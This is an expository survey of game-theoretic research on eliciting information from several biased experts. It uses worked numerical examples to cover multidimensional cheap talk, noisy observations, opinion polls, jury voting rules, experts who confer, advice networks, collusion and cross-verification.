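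Their local deterrence condition identifies the sets that allow full revelation. With two issues and two known bias directions that don't lie along one line, the condition depends on the arrows that point straight inward from each smooth point on the set's edge. Full revelation is possible exactly when none of these arrows lies strictly between the two bias directions. If one does, every short move into the set from that point pleases at least one expert. In the disk example, the arrow at the lower left points along (1, 1), between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the condition fails there. If the experts can't profit from small lies near the edge, the decision-maker can also deter large lies everywhere.

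When the directions are uncertain, a single punishment has to deter every possible type of expert. Meyer and colleagues show that if full revelation is possible for each pair of directions the decision-maker might face, it is also possible when the decision-maker doesn't know which pair is the true one. With two issues, the decision-maker can apply the min rule to the two directions that are furthest apart, but with three or more, checking only the extreme directions isn't enough.

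These results are compatible with Ambrus and Takahashi's finding that full revelation on a disk is possible for short biases but never with small punishments. The two settings differ in what the decision-maker knows about the lengths of the biases. The equilibria on the disk depend on punishments that overshoot, and these stop working when a bias might be arbitrarily long, as in Meyer and colleagues' setting. In an earlier discussion paper, Meyer and colleagues showed that for two issues and known lengths, an equilibrium with small punishments exists exactly when full revelation would be possible with arbitrarily long biases.

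The min rule still requires an odd belief. After reports of (0.50, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.50), a decision-maker who thought that one expert was right and the other mistaken would choose a point between the reports, such as (0.505, 0.505). The min rule chooses (0.50, 0.50), which requires a different belief. Meyer and colleagues assume that nobody in the game expects mistakes, so their result shows that unexpected mistakes do little harm, but not how people would behave if they knew mistakes were possible.

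### Planning for mistakes

Ambrus and Lu assume everyone knows that experts sometimes make errors, and ask how much the decision-maker can still learn. They start with replacement noise, the kind in Battaglini's test, where an expert usually sees the exact state but occasionally sees an unrelated one. When the possible states form a line that is long compared with the experts' biases, they find equilibria as close as desired to full revelation, provided errors are rare enough.

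In these equilibria, neither expert's report means much alone. Suppose the state is between 0 and 100, and divide the range into 100 cells of length 1, numbered from 0 to 99. Expert 2 reports the last digit of the cell's number. Expert 1 adds the number's two digits and reports the last digit of the sum. (This labelling is an illustration with convenient numbers; Ambrus and Lu's construction is more general.)

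If the state is 47.3, it is in cell 47. Expert 2 reports 7, and expert 1 reports 1, the last digit of 4 + 7 = 11. The decision-maker infers that the first digit is 4 and chooses 47.5, the middle of the cell. If expert 1 reports 2 instead, the reports point to cell 57. If expert 2 instead reports 8, they point to cell 38, so trying to raise the action by one cell lowers it by nine.

Every lie moves the action by at least nine cells. If expert 1 instead reported the first digit of the cell's number and expert 2 the second, expert 2 could move the action by just one cell, for example by turning 47 into 48.

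A jump of nine cells deters any expert whose bias is at most 4, in either direction. The experts don't need to lean the same way in every state. With biases of 3, the decision-maker's expected loss is 0.083, compared with 9 from delegating to one expert and 97 from the best equilibrium with a single expert.

Every pair of digits identifies a cell, so every combination of reports is possible and the decision-maker never has to invent a belief to interpret one. If errors are rare, the experts still strictly prefer to tell the truth. The code therefore still works under replacement noise, although Battaglini showed that exact full revelation on a line generally doesn't. Ambrus and Lu explain that the cells can shrink indefinitely as the range grows, but the codes do not converge to a fully revealing code.

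Errors have to be very rare for the code to be worthwhile. If each expert sees an unrelated state once in a thousand times, the code's expected loss is about 3.4, compared with about 10.7 from delegating to an equally error-prone expert with a bias of 3. At one error in a hundred, delegation is better, with an expected loss of about 26 compared with 33 for the code. Errors hurt the code more because a mistake by either expert ruins it, while delegation depends on only one expert.

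The range also has to be long enough. On a range of 1,000, each expert could use 100 symbols, which would shrink the cells to 0.1 while a lie would still move the action by about ten. But with equal biases and equal cells, this labelling fails for any number of symbols once the biases exceed a sixteenth of the range, so it can't help the decision-maker in the opening example, where the biases are a fifth of the range.

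### When observations never match exactly

Under continuous noise, each expert's observation is spread over a short interval around the state, so the two almost never see the same number. The code fails at the borders between cells. If expert 1 sees 47.01 and expert 2 sees 46.99, they honestly report 1 and 6, and the decision-maker chooses 56.5. If they swap observations, the decision-maker chooses 37.5. The code still works under replacement noise but badly violates diagonal continuity, as Meyer and colleagues point out about this type of equilibrium.

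Such accidents also give the experts a reason to lie. If expert 1 is biased upward, he minds ending up at 56.5 less than ending up at 37.5, so after seeing 46.99 he would rather report cell 47. Expert 2 anticipates this and also begins to report cell 47 slightly too early, which encourages expert 1 to switch even earlier. Ambrus and Lu show how such shifts can unravel the whole code. They don't know in general how much the experts can reveal in a single round under continuous noise, so they change how the experts communicate.

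One solution uses a neutral mediator and requires an unbounded range of possible states. Suppose each expert's observation is within 1 of the state, so two honest reports never differ by more than 2. The experts report privately to the mediator, who passes both reports to the decision-maker if they differ by at most 2. Otherwise, the mediator draws a random number from a distribution with such heavy tails that the number's expected distance from the truth is infinite, and sends the decision-maker a plausible pair of reports near that number.

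An expert who sees 10 and reports 10.1 will usually go undetected, but the other expert may have seen 8.05, which is compatible with 10 and not with 10.1. The chance of this is small, but the expected loss if it happens is infinite, so the expert tells the truth. The decision-maker learns both observations exactly, even when the noise isn't small.

The threat of infinite loss is also this scheme's weakness. The scheme needs an unbounded range and a mediator who will send the decision-maker false reports. If the messages themselves can get garbled, however rarely, even honest experts face an infinite expected loss and no longer have a reason to be honest.

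The other solution needs no mediator and also works on a long bounded range. The experts speak in two rounds, and in the first, expert 1 says where the borders between cells should be. Suppose expert 1 sees 47.3 and knows that expert 2's observation is within 0.5 of this. Expert 1 then announces borders at 46.8, 47.8 and so on, which puts both observations in the same cell. In the second round, the experts identify the cell using a code like the one above. The announcement reveals that expert 1's observation ends in .3, and the code reveals that it is 47.3. Announcing different borders would risk a mismatch and a large jump in the action.

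This works only for some kinds of noise, because expert 1 must know exactly how far away expert 2's observation could be. Ambrus and Lu regard their constructions mainly as recommendations for a decision-maker who can design the conversation, and don't claim that experts would arrive at such codes by themselves.

### More experts or more time

Battaglini's *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004) considers several experts who each observe the state with noise. The decision-maker would like to average their observations to cancel out the errors. But using an expert's observation on an issue where that expert is biased gives the expert influence over that issue, and therefore a reason to lie. With two experts and two issues, asking each expert only about the issue where their interests match the decision-maker's uses one observation per issue. Battaglini finds that full revelation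 is therefore never possible, although the loss from poor communication approaches zero as the observations become more precise or the experts more numerous. Ambrus and Lu note that his results require a multidimensional, unbounded space in which the decision-maker initially considers every region equally likely.

More experts can also help on a bounded range. Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of experts grows. It survives replacement noise, allows biases comparable in size to the whole range, and works even if each expert can send only two different messages.

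Time can substitute for extra experts. Ambrus and Lu describe a 2008 model by Eső and Fong in which the experts and the decision-maker interact continuously and delay reduces payoffs. In this model, full revelation is still possible with replacement noise if the decision-maker is more patient than the experts and certain other conditions hold.

### Equilibria that survive every kind of small noise

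*Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) sets a stricter standard, requiring every strategy to remain nearly optimal under any sufficiently small noise, even if the players disagree about what form the noise takes. On a bounded line, for almost all preferences and prior distributions, only what Lu calls coordination-free equilibria meet this standard. In these equilibria, the experts' messages divide the range into intervals, and only one expert's message changes at each border.

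In the digit code, both experts usually have to change their messages at the same border, so each worries about which side the other will report. In a coordination-free equilibrium, the expert whose message changes at a border is indifferent between the two actions there, and the other expert has no strong reason to respond to a misjudgment.

For the opposing biases of 0.2 in the opening example, the best equilibrium of this kind has three intervals. The upward-biased expert says whether the state is below 0.067, and the downward-biased expert says whether it is above 0.933. The decision-maker's expected loss is 0.054, not much better than the 0.061 from consulting one expert.

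Delegating the decision to either expert would give a loss of only 0.04. With equal and opposing biases of any size b below 1/4, delegation does better than every coordination-free equilibrium in the running example. Neighboring intervals must differ in length by 4b, which keeps the expected loss above 4b²/3, while the loss from delegation is b². A longer range doesn't change this. Extra experts can't bring the outcome close to full revelation either, as long as none of their biases is close to zero.

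Ambrus and Lu conclude the opposite, that consulting two experts is better than delegating if the range is long enough. Their one-round result assumes that both experts nearly always see exactly the same thing. That may be reasonable if they are reading the same document, but experts who estimate a budget separately will rarely reach the same figure. For such questions, Lu's result seems the better guide, unless the decision-maker can arrange something like the mediator or the two-round code.

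In the preliminary paper *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, Lu (2018) reaches some of the same equilibria more simply. He assumes that each expert's messages have a natural order from low to high, and that a higher message from either expert always raises the action. The order is easy to justify if experts are sincere, meaning that in every state each prefers the resulting action to any equilibrium action that goes with a different message of their own. The assumption about the action is reasonable if messages can be misunderstood, because a decision-maker who hears an unexpected combination can't tell whether a high message has been mistaken for a low one or the reverse, and so chooses an action between those that suit the two readings.

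With biases of fixed size, upward-biased experts are then informative about low states, and downward-biased experts are informative about high states, as in the three-interval example. When the prior is uniform and losses are quadratic, a decision-maker who can choose from a large pool of experts needs only the least biased expert in each direction.

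## Many people who each know a little: polls, committees and juries

A government that wants to know whether a policy works can ask thousands of people, each of whom has seen a little of its effects. The experts discussed so far mostly observed the state itself, perhaps with some error, so a large disagreement signaled a problem. When each person has only a little of the evidence, honest people often disagree, so one report is a poor check on another.

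Suppose the state θ is the share of patients whom a drug helps, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Each of n doctors has tried the drug on one patient and reports whether it helped. If everyone is honest and k doctors say it helped, Bayes' rule gives a distribution for θ proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The decision-maker's best action is the mean of this distribution, (k + 1)/(n + 2).

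The expected loss is then 1/(6(n + 2)), or 0.017 with eight doctors and 0.0016 with a hundred. It is never zero, so full revelation of the state is impossible even if nobody lies. Economists instead look for full aggregation, meaning that as the number of people asked grows, the decision converges to the one a fully informed decision-maker would take.

### Why honest answers crowd each other out

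One answer moves the estimate by 1/(n + 2). A doctor with an upward bias b whose patient wasn't helped would like the estimate to be b higher than the evidence justifies. Saying yes raises it by 1/(n + 2), which overshoots the doctor's ideal by more than honesty undershoots it only if 1/(n + 2) is more than 2b. So the doctor stays honest only if

b ≤ 1/(2(n + 2)).

The more honest colleagues a doctor has, the less one answer moves the estimate, so exaggerating carries less risk of pushing it too high. With b = 0.05, at most eight doctors can all be truthful. If the decision-maker trusted nine, a false yes would raise the estimate by 0.091, leaving it 0.041 above the doctor's ideal. An honest no would leave it 0.05 below, so the doctor would prefer to lie.

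*Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) derives this condition for decision-makers who also have their own signal, and uses it to study who talks to whom in a network. At the limit, where n + 2 equals 1/(2b), the expected loss is b/3. Eight doctors with a bias of 0.05 are at this limit, so the expected loss is 0.0167, slightly more than the 0.0159 from one equally biased expert who knows θ exactly.

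The limit applies to equilibria in which each person either tells the truth or says nothing useful. Galeotti and colleagues give an example in which a second adviser who can't be fully truthful alongside the first can still convey some information by lying only some of the time. The crowding also depends on how people's signals combine to determine the state. Galeotti and colleagues point out that it disappears in a model by Hagenbach and Koessler, where the state is the sum of everyone's independent signals. Each report then covers a separate part of the sum, so it moves the estimate by the same amount however many others there are.

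### Polls

Morgan and Stocken (2008) applied this reasoning to opinion polls. In their model, a policymaker with the median ideology polls a sample of citizens, who differ in ideology and each have a yes/no signal about the state. According to *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008), Morgan and Stocken prove that everyone can answer truthfully in equilibrium only if the sample is small and ideologies are fairly similar. Once the sample exceeds some finite size, it is never an equilibrium for everyone to answer truthfully.

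A large poll can still aggregate the information fully if there are enough citizens on both sides of the policymaker. Citizens then divide into centrists, who answer truthfully, and extremists, who give the answer that suits their ideology regardless of what they have seen. As the poll grows, the centrists' share of the sample shrinks toward zero, but their number grows without limit.

A rough calculation with the formula above shows how both can be true. Suppose biases are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the policymaker knows each person's bias and ignores the extremists. In a poll of 10,000, about 99 people, those with biases within 0.005 of zero, answer truthfully. In a poll of a million, about 999 do. The number of truthful answers grows only with the square root of the sample size.

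If the policymaker is ideologically isolated, full aggregation is impossible. In the doctors' example, if everyone's bias is at least 0.05, a poll of a million contains no more truthful answers than a poll of eight.

Morgan and Stocken also show that the usual statistics mislead when respondents are strategic. Suppose one respondent in ten is a centrist, the extremists are evenly split, and nobody can tell who is which. If the true share is 80%, only 53% will say yes. A pollster who knows the proportions can correct for this, but the correction multiplies the margin of error by ten. For a sample of a thousand, it rises from the usual 3 points to about 30.

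All of this assumes that people will lie for any gain, however small. In the doctors' example with b = 0.05, lying helps the liar most when the decision-maker trusts 18 people, and it then lowers the liar's loss by 0.0025. With a thousand people, lying lowers that loss by only 0.0001. A slight dislike of lying could therefore keep people honest in very small and very large polls, but not in some polls of intermediate size.

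Politicians competing for office raise further problems. In a 2005 model by Meirowitz, also covered by Bernhardt and colleagues, two candidates see the same poll and respond by adopting the same platform. Voters almost always have a reason to misreport what they want, and a voter right of center may claim to be further right to move both platforms in that direction. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024) consider candidates who each have private information about which policies work. If both candidates care only about winning, voters do no better than they would if one candidate's information were used efficiently.

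Morgan and Stocken find that when there are only two policies, citizens convey some information by voting directly on the policy in a referendum, even when a poll would convey none. The rule for counting votes in a referendum is fixed in advance, whereas a policymaker can interpret poll answers in whatever way suits them.

### Juries and the vote that decides

A fixed counting rule creates a different problem. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a majority is more likely than any one person to pick the better of two options. Most proofs assume that people vote sincerely, meaning that each votes as they would if deciding alone. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting need not be an equilibrium, even among people with identical goals.

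Suppose a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, each juror's private impression is right 70% of the time, and each juror wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. (Real jurors should have a higher standard, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.) A juror's vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven vote according to their impressions, a juror with an impression of innocence must weigh it against eleven impressions of guilt, and the odds of guilt are almost 4,800 to 1. That juror should vote to convict, and the same reasoning applies to every other juror with an impression of innocence.

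If everyone voted to convict regardless of their own impression, the other votes would carry no information. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) works out how jurors would vote instead. In the example, jurors who think the defendant guilty vote to convict, and those who think the defendant innocent do so 82% of the time. One juror's impression that the defendant is innocent then just balances the evidence from eleven votes to convict.

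The jury convicts 21% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones. A rule requiring seven votes would make sincere voting an equilibrium and cut these errors to 4% and 12%. A single juror would be wrong less often than twelve under the unanimity rule. Enlarging the jury doesn't help, since a jury of three convicts only 14% of innocent defendants. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that in large juries both errors vanish under other voting rules but not under unanimity.

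McLennan's *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* gives the main reply to the idea that strategic voting undermines the jury theorem. When voters share a goal, the combination of strategies that is best for the group is an equilibrium, because any change that helped one voter would help them all. So wherever sincere voting would lead to good decisions, some equilibrium does at least as well. This is reassuring about majority rule, but not about unanimity in the example, where sincere jurors would convict only 1.4% of guilty defendants.

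One can also doubt whether jurors reason this way. In the laboratory, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that many people voted to convict against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous, roughly as predicted. But Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, stress that people often fail to see how strong several weak signals are together. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one signal raises it to 9%. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises it to 50%, but someone who averages the two will still say 9%. A juror who averages signals this way will misjudge the evidence in the other eleven votes.

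### Talking before the vote

Real jurors talk before they vote, and the simplest way to model this is to add a straw vote before the binding one. If all twelve jurors have the same standard of proof, each can report their impression honestly, and everyone can then vote according to the total. In the example, the unanimous jury now convicts whenever seven or more jurors have the impression of guilt, so its error rates fall to the 4% and 12% of the seven-vote rule.

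*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) identifies general conditions under which jurors vote sincerely if they can communicate first, or if a divided jury leads to a mistrial. A mistrial rule helps because one vote can then block either a conviction or an acquittal that everyone else wants, so a juror whose vote matters can no longer assume that the others think the defendant guilty. Coughlan finds that when jurors vote sincerely in these settings, unanimity performs better than any other rule.

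Jurors with different standards may have a reason to lie in the straw vote. Suppose one juror would convict on seven impressions of guilt out of twelve, but suspects that another requires eight. If the first juror's own impression is of innocence, reporting guilt may win over the stricter colleague when the true count is seven. Under unanimity the lie is also safe, because if it persuades more lenient colleagues to convict when the true count is only six, the juror who lied can still vote to acquit. Under majority rule a single juror has no veto, so the lie could lead to a conviction that the juror doesn't want.

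Austen-Smith and Feddersen generalized this argument in 2006, showing that unanimity supports fully honest debate only if everyone knows that all the members have the same preferences. Any other rule also supports honest debate whenever unanimity does, and majority rule can sometimes support it even when members are unsure of one another's preferences. Feddersen had already told Chen in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. Coughlan's defense of unanimity is therefore most convincing for groups whose members disagree only about the facts.

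### Rewarding people who agree with the majority

In *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008) let the decision-maker commit to a rule in advance, and find that almost all the information can then be extracted with little loss to the decision-maker. In their example, a commander wants to attack if the enemy is weak, and asks field officers whether it is. If the officers prefer to avoid battle whatever the enemy's strength, they will always say that the enemy is strong unless the commander has committed to a rule.

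The commander therefore asks each officer for an assessment and their preferred action. Usually the commander follows the majority's assessment. But with a small probability, the commander picks one officer at random for scrutiny. If that officer's assessment agrees with the majority's, the commander takes the action the officer asked for. Otherwise the commander chooses an action at random.

Suppose five officers all want to avoid battle, and each sees the enemy's strength correctly 95% of the time. An officer who sees a weak enemy and reports a strong one changes the majority only if the other four are evenly split, which happens 1.4% of the time. The lie also cuts the officer's chance of agreeing with the majority from 95% to 6%. The officer does better to report honestly if the commander scrutinizes someone at least 13% of the time. If the officers are right 99% of the time, scrutiny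 0.6% of the time is enough.

With many officers, even inaccurate ones can be honest with little loss to the commander. As the group grows, each officer's chance of swinging the decision shrinks faster than the chance of being scrutinized. The commander doesn't need to know what any officer wants. When signals are accurate, a group of fewer than half the officers can't gain by colluding.

Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge limits to their scheme. After hearing the reports, the commander would rather follow the majority than grant a scrutinized officer's wish, so he must commit to the scheme in advance, which cheap talk rules out. A jury comes closer to having such a commitment, since its rules exist before the trial begins. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium, because if every officer says that the enemy is strong, they all agree with the majority and all avoid the battle. Officers whose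 reports hardly matter also have little reason to find out how strong the enemy is.

This last problem affects elections too. In *Elections with Opinion Polls*, Gomberg and Hoshino (2025) study voters for whom it takes effort to learn about the alternatives and to follow polls about the likely margin. In the equilibrium where voters acquire information, the chance of a correct choice doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, though polls can raise that chance.

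### When no report says anything about another

The officers' scheme needs their observations to be correlated, because it tests each report against the majority's view. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025) assumes no such correlation. In its example, a chief executive deciding on a new product has to ask the marketing manager about demand and the production manager about costs, and neither manager's information bears on the other's.

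Suppose each manager's news is worth −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the chief executive values a launch at the total of the two. Both managers value it at the total plus 3, so they always want a launch. A single manager who knew both pieces of news would always recommend a launch, so the chief executive would learn nothing.

When the news is divided among the managers, the chief executive can reject the product if the reported total is negative, launch it if the total is zero, and launch it with probability one-third if the total is positive. Suppose a manager exaggerates by one step. If the true total is −1, the product is launched instead of rejected, and the manager gains 2. If the true total is 0, the probability of a launch falls from 1 to one-third, and because a launch is then worth 3 to the manager, the manager loses 2. The two cases are equally likely, so the gain and loss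 cancel out and honesty is optimal. The chief executive's expected payoff is 0.148, which is a third of the payoff under full information but better than the zero from a single informed manager.

With very many people, the best rule is to accept when the total of their reports is in a middle range and to reject when it is low or extremely high. Rejecting extremely high totals in effect punishes excessive agreement in the direction of the shared bias. Everyone is hurt when the very best projects are rejected, but such totals are rare when people are honest and relatively more likely when someone exaggerates, so this punishment does the least harm of those available.

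In Best and colleagues' model, the decision-maker's payoff never approaches the full-information level, however many people there are, because the model divides a fixed amount of information among them. In Gerardi and colleagues' model, as in the polls, each new person adds information, so a small part of the population eventually knows enough to identify the state. Best and colleagues note that if extra people added information in their model, the conflict of interest would also disappear in the limit, even without cross-checking.

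Their decision-maker doesn't strictly need to commit, because a neutral mediator could collect the reports and pass on only a recommendation. But the mediator would have to keep the reports secret, because a chief executive who saw two glowing reports would launch the product.

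## Experts who confer first, and advice that travels through networks

A decision-maker can learn more from experts who confer before giving advice, even though conferring also lets them coordinate their answers. Wolinsky (1999), in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, found this for experts who each hold a piece of the evidence and share a large bias. They reveal nothing useful if they can't talk to each other, something if they can all confer, and can reveal even more if they can confer only within smaller groups.

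### Four engineers and a launch

Suppose a manager asks four engineers whether to launch a product. Each has tested one component, and each component passes with probability 1/4, independently of the others. A launch with S passes is worth S − 1.2 to the manager and S − 2.3 to every engineer, and not launching is worth zero to everyone. The manager therefore wants to launch with two passes, while the engineers want at least three. Without advice, the manager expects one pass and doesn't launch. (The numbers are an illustration, not Wolinsky's.)

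If the engineers report separately, each report matters only when it changes the decision. Suppose an engineer's component passed, and reporting this would tip the manager into launching. Since the manager would not have launched otherwise, the other three reports must imply at most 1.2 passes on average. The engineer's own pass brings the total to at most 2.2, which is too few for the engineer to want a launch, so the engineer reports a failure. An engineer whose component really failed wants a launch even less. The engineers therefore report failures whether or not they happened, and the manager learns nothing.

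If all four confer, they know S and recommend a launch when S is at least 3. The manager follows this advice, because when they don't recommend a launch, the expected number of passes is only 0.89. The manager's expected payoff rises from zero to 0.095.

If the engineers confer only in pairs, each pair recommends a launch when both of its components passed, and the manager launches if either pair recommends it. A pair's recommendation matters only when the other pair hasn't made one. In that case the other pair has 0.4 passes on average, so a pair with two passes expects 2.4 in total, just enough to want a launch. A pair with one pass expects 1.4, so it doesn't recommend a launch. The manager's expected payoff is 0.152, compared with 0.264 if the manager knew every result.

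The gain comes from cases with exactly two passes, both in the same pair. Four engineers who had conferred would know there were only two and would advise against launching. The pair with both passes recommends a launch because the other pair might have a third. If the engineers needed 2.5 passes instead of 2.3, that possibility wouldn't be enough for the pair to recommend a launch, and the arrangement would fail. The right grouping therefore depends on the size of the conflict.

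Wolinsky also finds that a decision-maker who can commit to a rule in advance can sometimes get the best outcome in all but one state.

Whether the manager gains from letting experts confer also depends on what they can prove. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, note that Wolinsky's experts can prove only news that goes against their bias. In the example, the engineers could prove a pass, which they would rather hide, but not a failure. If they could prove a failure instead, every engineer with a failure would show it, and the manager could infer that the other components had passed. Separate reports would then reveal everything, so the manager would not need to let the engineers confer.

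### When two decision-makers are listening

In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl show that a second decision-maker can make separate reports valuable even when the experts can't prove their claims. In their example, experts advise two cities on whether to build solar plants. A cautious city wants to build only if the plant has at least a 75% chance of being cost-effective, and a keen city wants to build if the chance is at least 25%. The experts' threshold is 50%.

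Suppose the chance is 50% beforehand, and three experts each have a signal that is right 70% of the time. If only the cautious city is listening and everyone votes honestly, it builds only after three favorable votes, since two out of three would put the chance at only 70%. An expert with an unfavorable signal can therefore change the decision only when the other two signals are favorable. In that case a 70% chance is enough for the expert to want the plant, so the expert votes for it despite the unfavorable signal. The city therefore learns nothing from separate votes, but it follows a joint recommendation to build based on the majority of signals, because that implies a 78% chance.

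If both cities are listening, the keen one builds unless all three votes are unfavorable. An expert with an unfavorable signal thinks there is a 21% chance that the other two signals are favorable, in which case a false favorable vote still persuades the cautious city to build. But there is a 37% chance that the other two are unfavorable, and then the false vote makes the keen city build a plant that is only 7% likely to be cost-effective. An expert who cares equally about both cities therefore does better to vote honestly, so both cities learn everything the experts know.

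The experts would rather issue a joint recommendation, because both cities would then follow the majority, as the experts want. So the cities have to insist on separate votes. The votes must also be simultaneous, because Feddersen and Gradwohl find that the advice again stops being informative if the experts speak in turn.

### Experts who want to look competent

Bag and Sharma (2016), in *Secret Sequential Advice*, study two experts who care about their reputations but not about the decision. The second expert hears the first one's recommendation before speaking, and the public eventually learns which decision would have been right.

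If the public can see who recommended what, and experts are generally good, the second expert follows the first and adds no information. If the public sees only the decision, the second expert is sometimes willing to disagree, which can show the decision-maker that they are unusually well informed. Secrecy therefore never leads to worse decisions in this model and sometimes leads to better ones.

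Under secrecy, letting each expert revise their recommendation after hearing the other's can bring out everything both of them know. But the experts can achieve the same result if each speaks once and also says how reliable their information is, so the extra round helps because it lets them say more, not because they change each other's minds.

The case for secrecy depends on the public finding out who was right. Bag and Sharma contrast their result with a model by Visser and Swank in which the public never finds out, and a committee looks competent by agreeing. In that model, secrecy encourages false agreement, and openness works better.

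### When one expert's news changes the value of another's

Unlike the engineers' test results, which add up, some kinds of information multiply. In the leading example of *Cheap Talk with Two Senders and Complementary Information* (McGee and Yang, 2011), the best size for a factory is demand times production efficiency. The marketing manager knows only demand, and the production manager knows only efficiency. Suppose each manager wants the factory to be larger than the chief executive does by a fixed amount, which is b for the marketing manager.

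If the marketing manager exaggerates demand by d, the factory grows by d times x, where x is the chief executive's estimate of efficiency. The marketing manager would like this increase to be b but doesn't know x in advance. With quadratic losses, the best exaggeration is

d = b × (average of x) / (average of x²).

Suppose efficiency is uniform between 0 and 1. If the production manager reveals nothing, x is always 1/2 and the marketing manager wants to exaggerate by 2b. If the production manager reveals efficiency exactly, the average of x² rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the marketing manager wants to exaggerate by only 1.5b. So when one manager reveals more, it leads the other to reveal more too, whether their biases point the same way or in opposite directions. McGee and Yang find that this effect can reverse if each manager cares only about conditions in their own division.

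The chief executive could also let one manager decide after consulting the other. McGee and Yang show that the less biased manager should make the decision. If the biases are 0.1 and 0.15, the managers disagree by only 0.05, so they share more information with each other than they would with the chief executive. If the biases point the same way, delegating like this is better than asking both managers whenever asking both would be informative. If the biases are 0.1 and −0.15, the managers are 0.25 apart. With opposing biases, asking both is better unless the smaller bias is small enough.

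### Experts who agree on a story

Conferring is more dangerous when all the experts already know the same thing, because they can coordinate their lies but have no evidence to pool. Such lies defeat the lower-report rule, and adding experts doesn't solve the problem. Following the majority of three or more fully informed experts, as Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024), deters only an expert who lies alone. Three upward-biased experts can agree to add 0.1 to their reports, and none of them could then change the result alone.

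Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, studies a decision-maker who designs the rules for a committee whose members collude. Under fairly general conditions, full disclosure is possible exactly when no other outcome available to the committee would make some members better off without making others worse off.

On a line, two experts pass this test only if their biases point in opposite directions. With two issues, the biases from the earlier worked example, (3, 0) and (3, 4), also fail it, so Battaglini's scheme would fail if the experts could make a binding agreement to lie. Adding a third expert with a bias of (−6, −4) would help because the three biases would then sum to zero, and with squared-distance losses, any departure from the truth would hurt at least one expert.

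In his model of costly lying, Vaccari assumes that experts can discuss their plans but can't commit to them, so he considers only joint lies that no part of the group would want to abandon. Even with this restriction, no arrangement in which experts speak simultaneously both gives everyone their full-information payoff and resists collusion. Hearing experts with similar biases one after another doesn't work either. His protocol for experts with opposing biases achieves both goals by putting the burden of proof on the second speaker.

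Suppose "yes" is the right decision when the state is positive and "no" when it is negative. The first speaker always wants yes and the second always wants no. Each gains 1 from getting their way and loses the distance between their report and the true state. If the first speaker reports a positive state, the decision-maker chooses yes unless the second reports −1 or less. When the state is 0.3, the second speaker would lose 1.3 by reporting −1, which is more than the 1 gained from a no. When the state is −0.3 and the first speaker has lied, the second would lose only 0.7, so the second reports −1 and the decision-maker chooses no. In a cheap-talk game, the second speaker could report −1 in either state without losing anything, so the decision-maker would learn nothing from that report.

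### Experts who choose what to learn

Experts can also benefit from a decision-maker who checks their reports against each other. Suppose two forensic experts always want a conviction. The defendant is guilty with probability 30%, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before advising, the experts choose a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability 50%, so the judge convicts.

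A single expert couldn't make this work, because they would report a flag whatever the test showed, and the judge would ignore them. But if two experts see the same test result, the judge can acquit whenever their reports differ. Neither expert then gains by falsely reporting a flag, so the judge can trust matching reports. The court convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent. The judge is therefore wrong 30% of the time, the same error rate as acquitting everyone.

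*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* proves that this works in general for two experts who have the same preferences and choose what to learn. In some equilibrium, they get the best payoff that a single expert could get by committing in advance to report honestly, as in Bayesian persuasion. This is possible because the experts can choose the same test, so that any lie creates a contradiction, and because, for the test they like best, the decision-maker always has a response to contradictions that deters lying. The belief behind this response is fairly plausible, since the decision-maker can suppose that one of the two reports is true.

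Some equilibria give the decision-maker a better test than the experts' favorite. In one equilibrium of the courtroom example, the experts choose a perfect test because the judge would ignore them if they chose any other. More generally, for almost all prior probabilities, if the experts can gain from persuasion, some equilibrium also makes the decision-maker better off. In one of the article's examples, the experts' favorite test moves a probability of 45% to either 30% or 60%, and the decision-maker's original action is optimal either way. Another equilibrium uses a test that moves the probability to 20% or 80%, which does help the decision-maker. Matching reports can therefore show that the experts are reporting a test honestly, but not that they chose a good one.

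### When everyone gives and receives advice

In many organizations, the people who give advice also make decisions of their own. Galeotti and colleagues study a group in which everyone has a yes/no signal about the same state, makes a decision, and cares about everyone else's decision too. When messages are private, a speaker can be honest with a listener only if their biases differ by at most

1/(2(k + 3)),

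where k is the number of people, including the speaker, who tell that listener the truth. The limit falls as k rises because of the crowding effect that also limits honest answers in polls.

Suppose five people, A to E, have biases of −0.09, −0.045, 0, 0.045 and 0.09. The limit is 0.1 for a listener who hears two honest messages and 0.083 for one who hears three. Each person has two colleagues within 0.09, but a third honest message would have to come from someone at least 0.09 away. So nobody can hear more than two. In one of the best equilibria, each person hears from the two colleagues with the closest views:

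- A hears from B and C.
- B hears from A and C.
- C hears from B and D.
- D hears from C and E.
- E hears from C and D.

The part of the loss that comes from uncertainty falls from 0.056 to 0.033 for each decision.

C tells everyone the truth, but A tells only B. A has few colleagues with similar views, so C's message has a large effect on A's decision. C already hears from B and D, so if A also reported to C, A's message would have less effect and A would be tempted to slant it. Galeotti and colleagues find this pattern more generally, with moderates informing extremists but not always the reverse.

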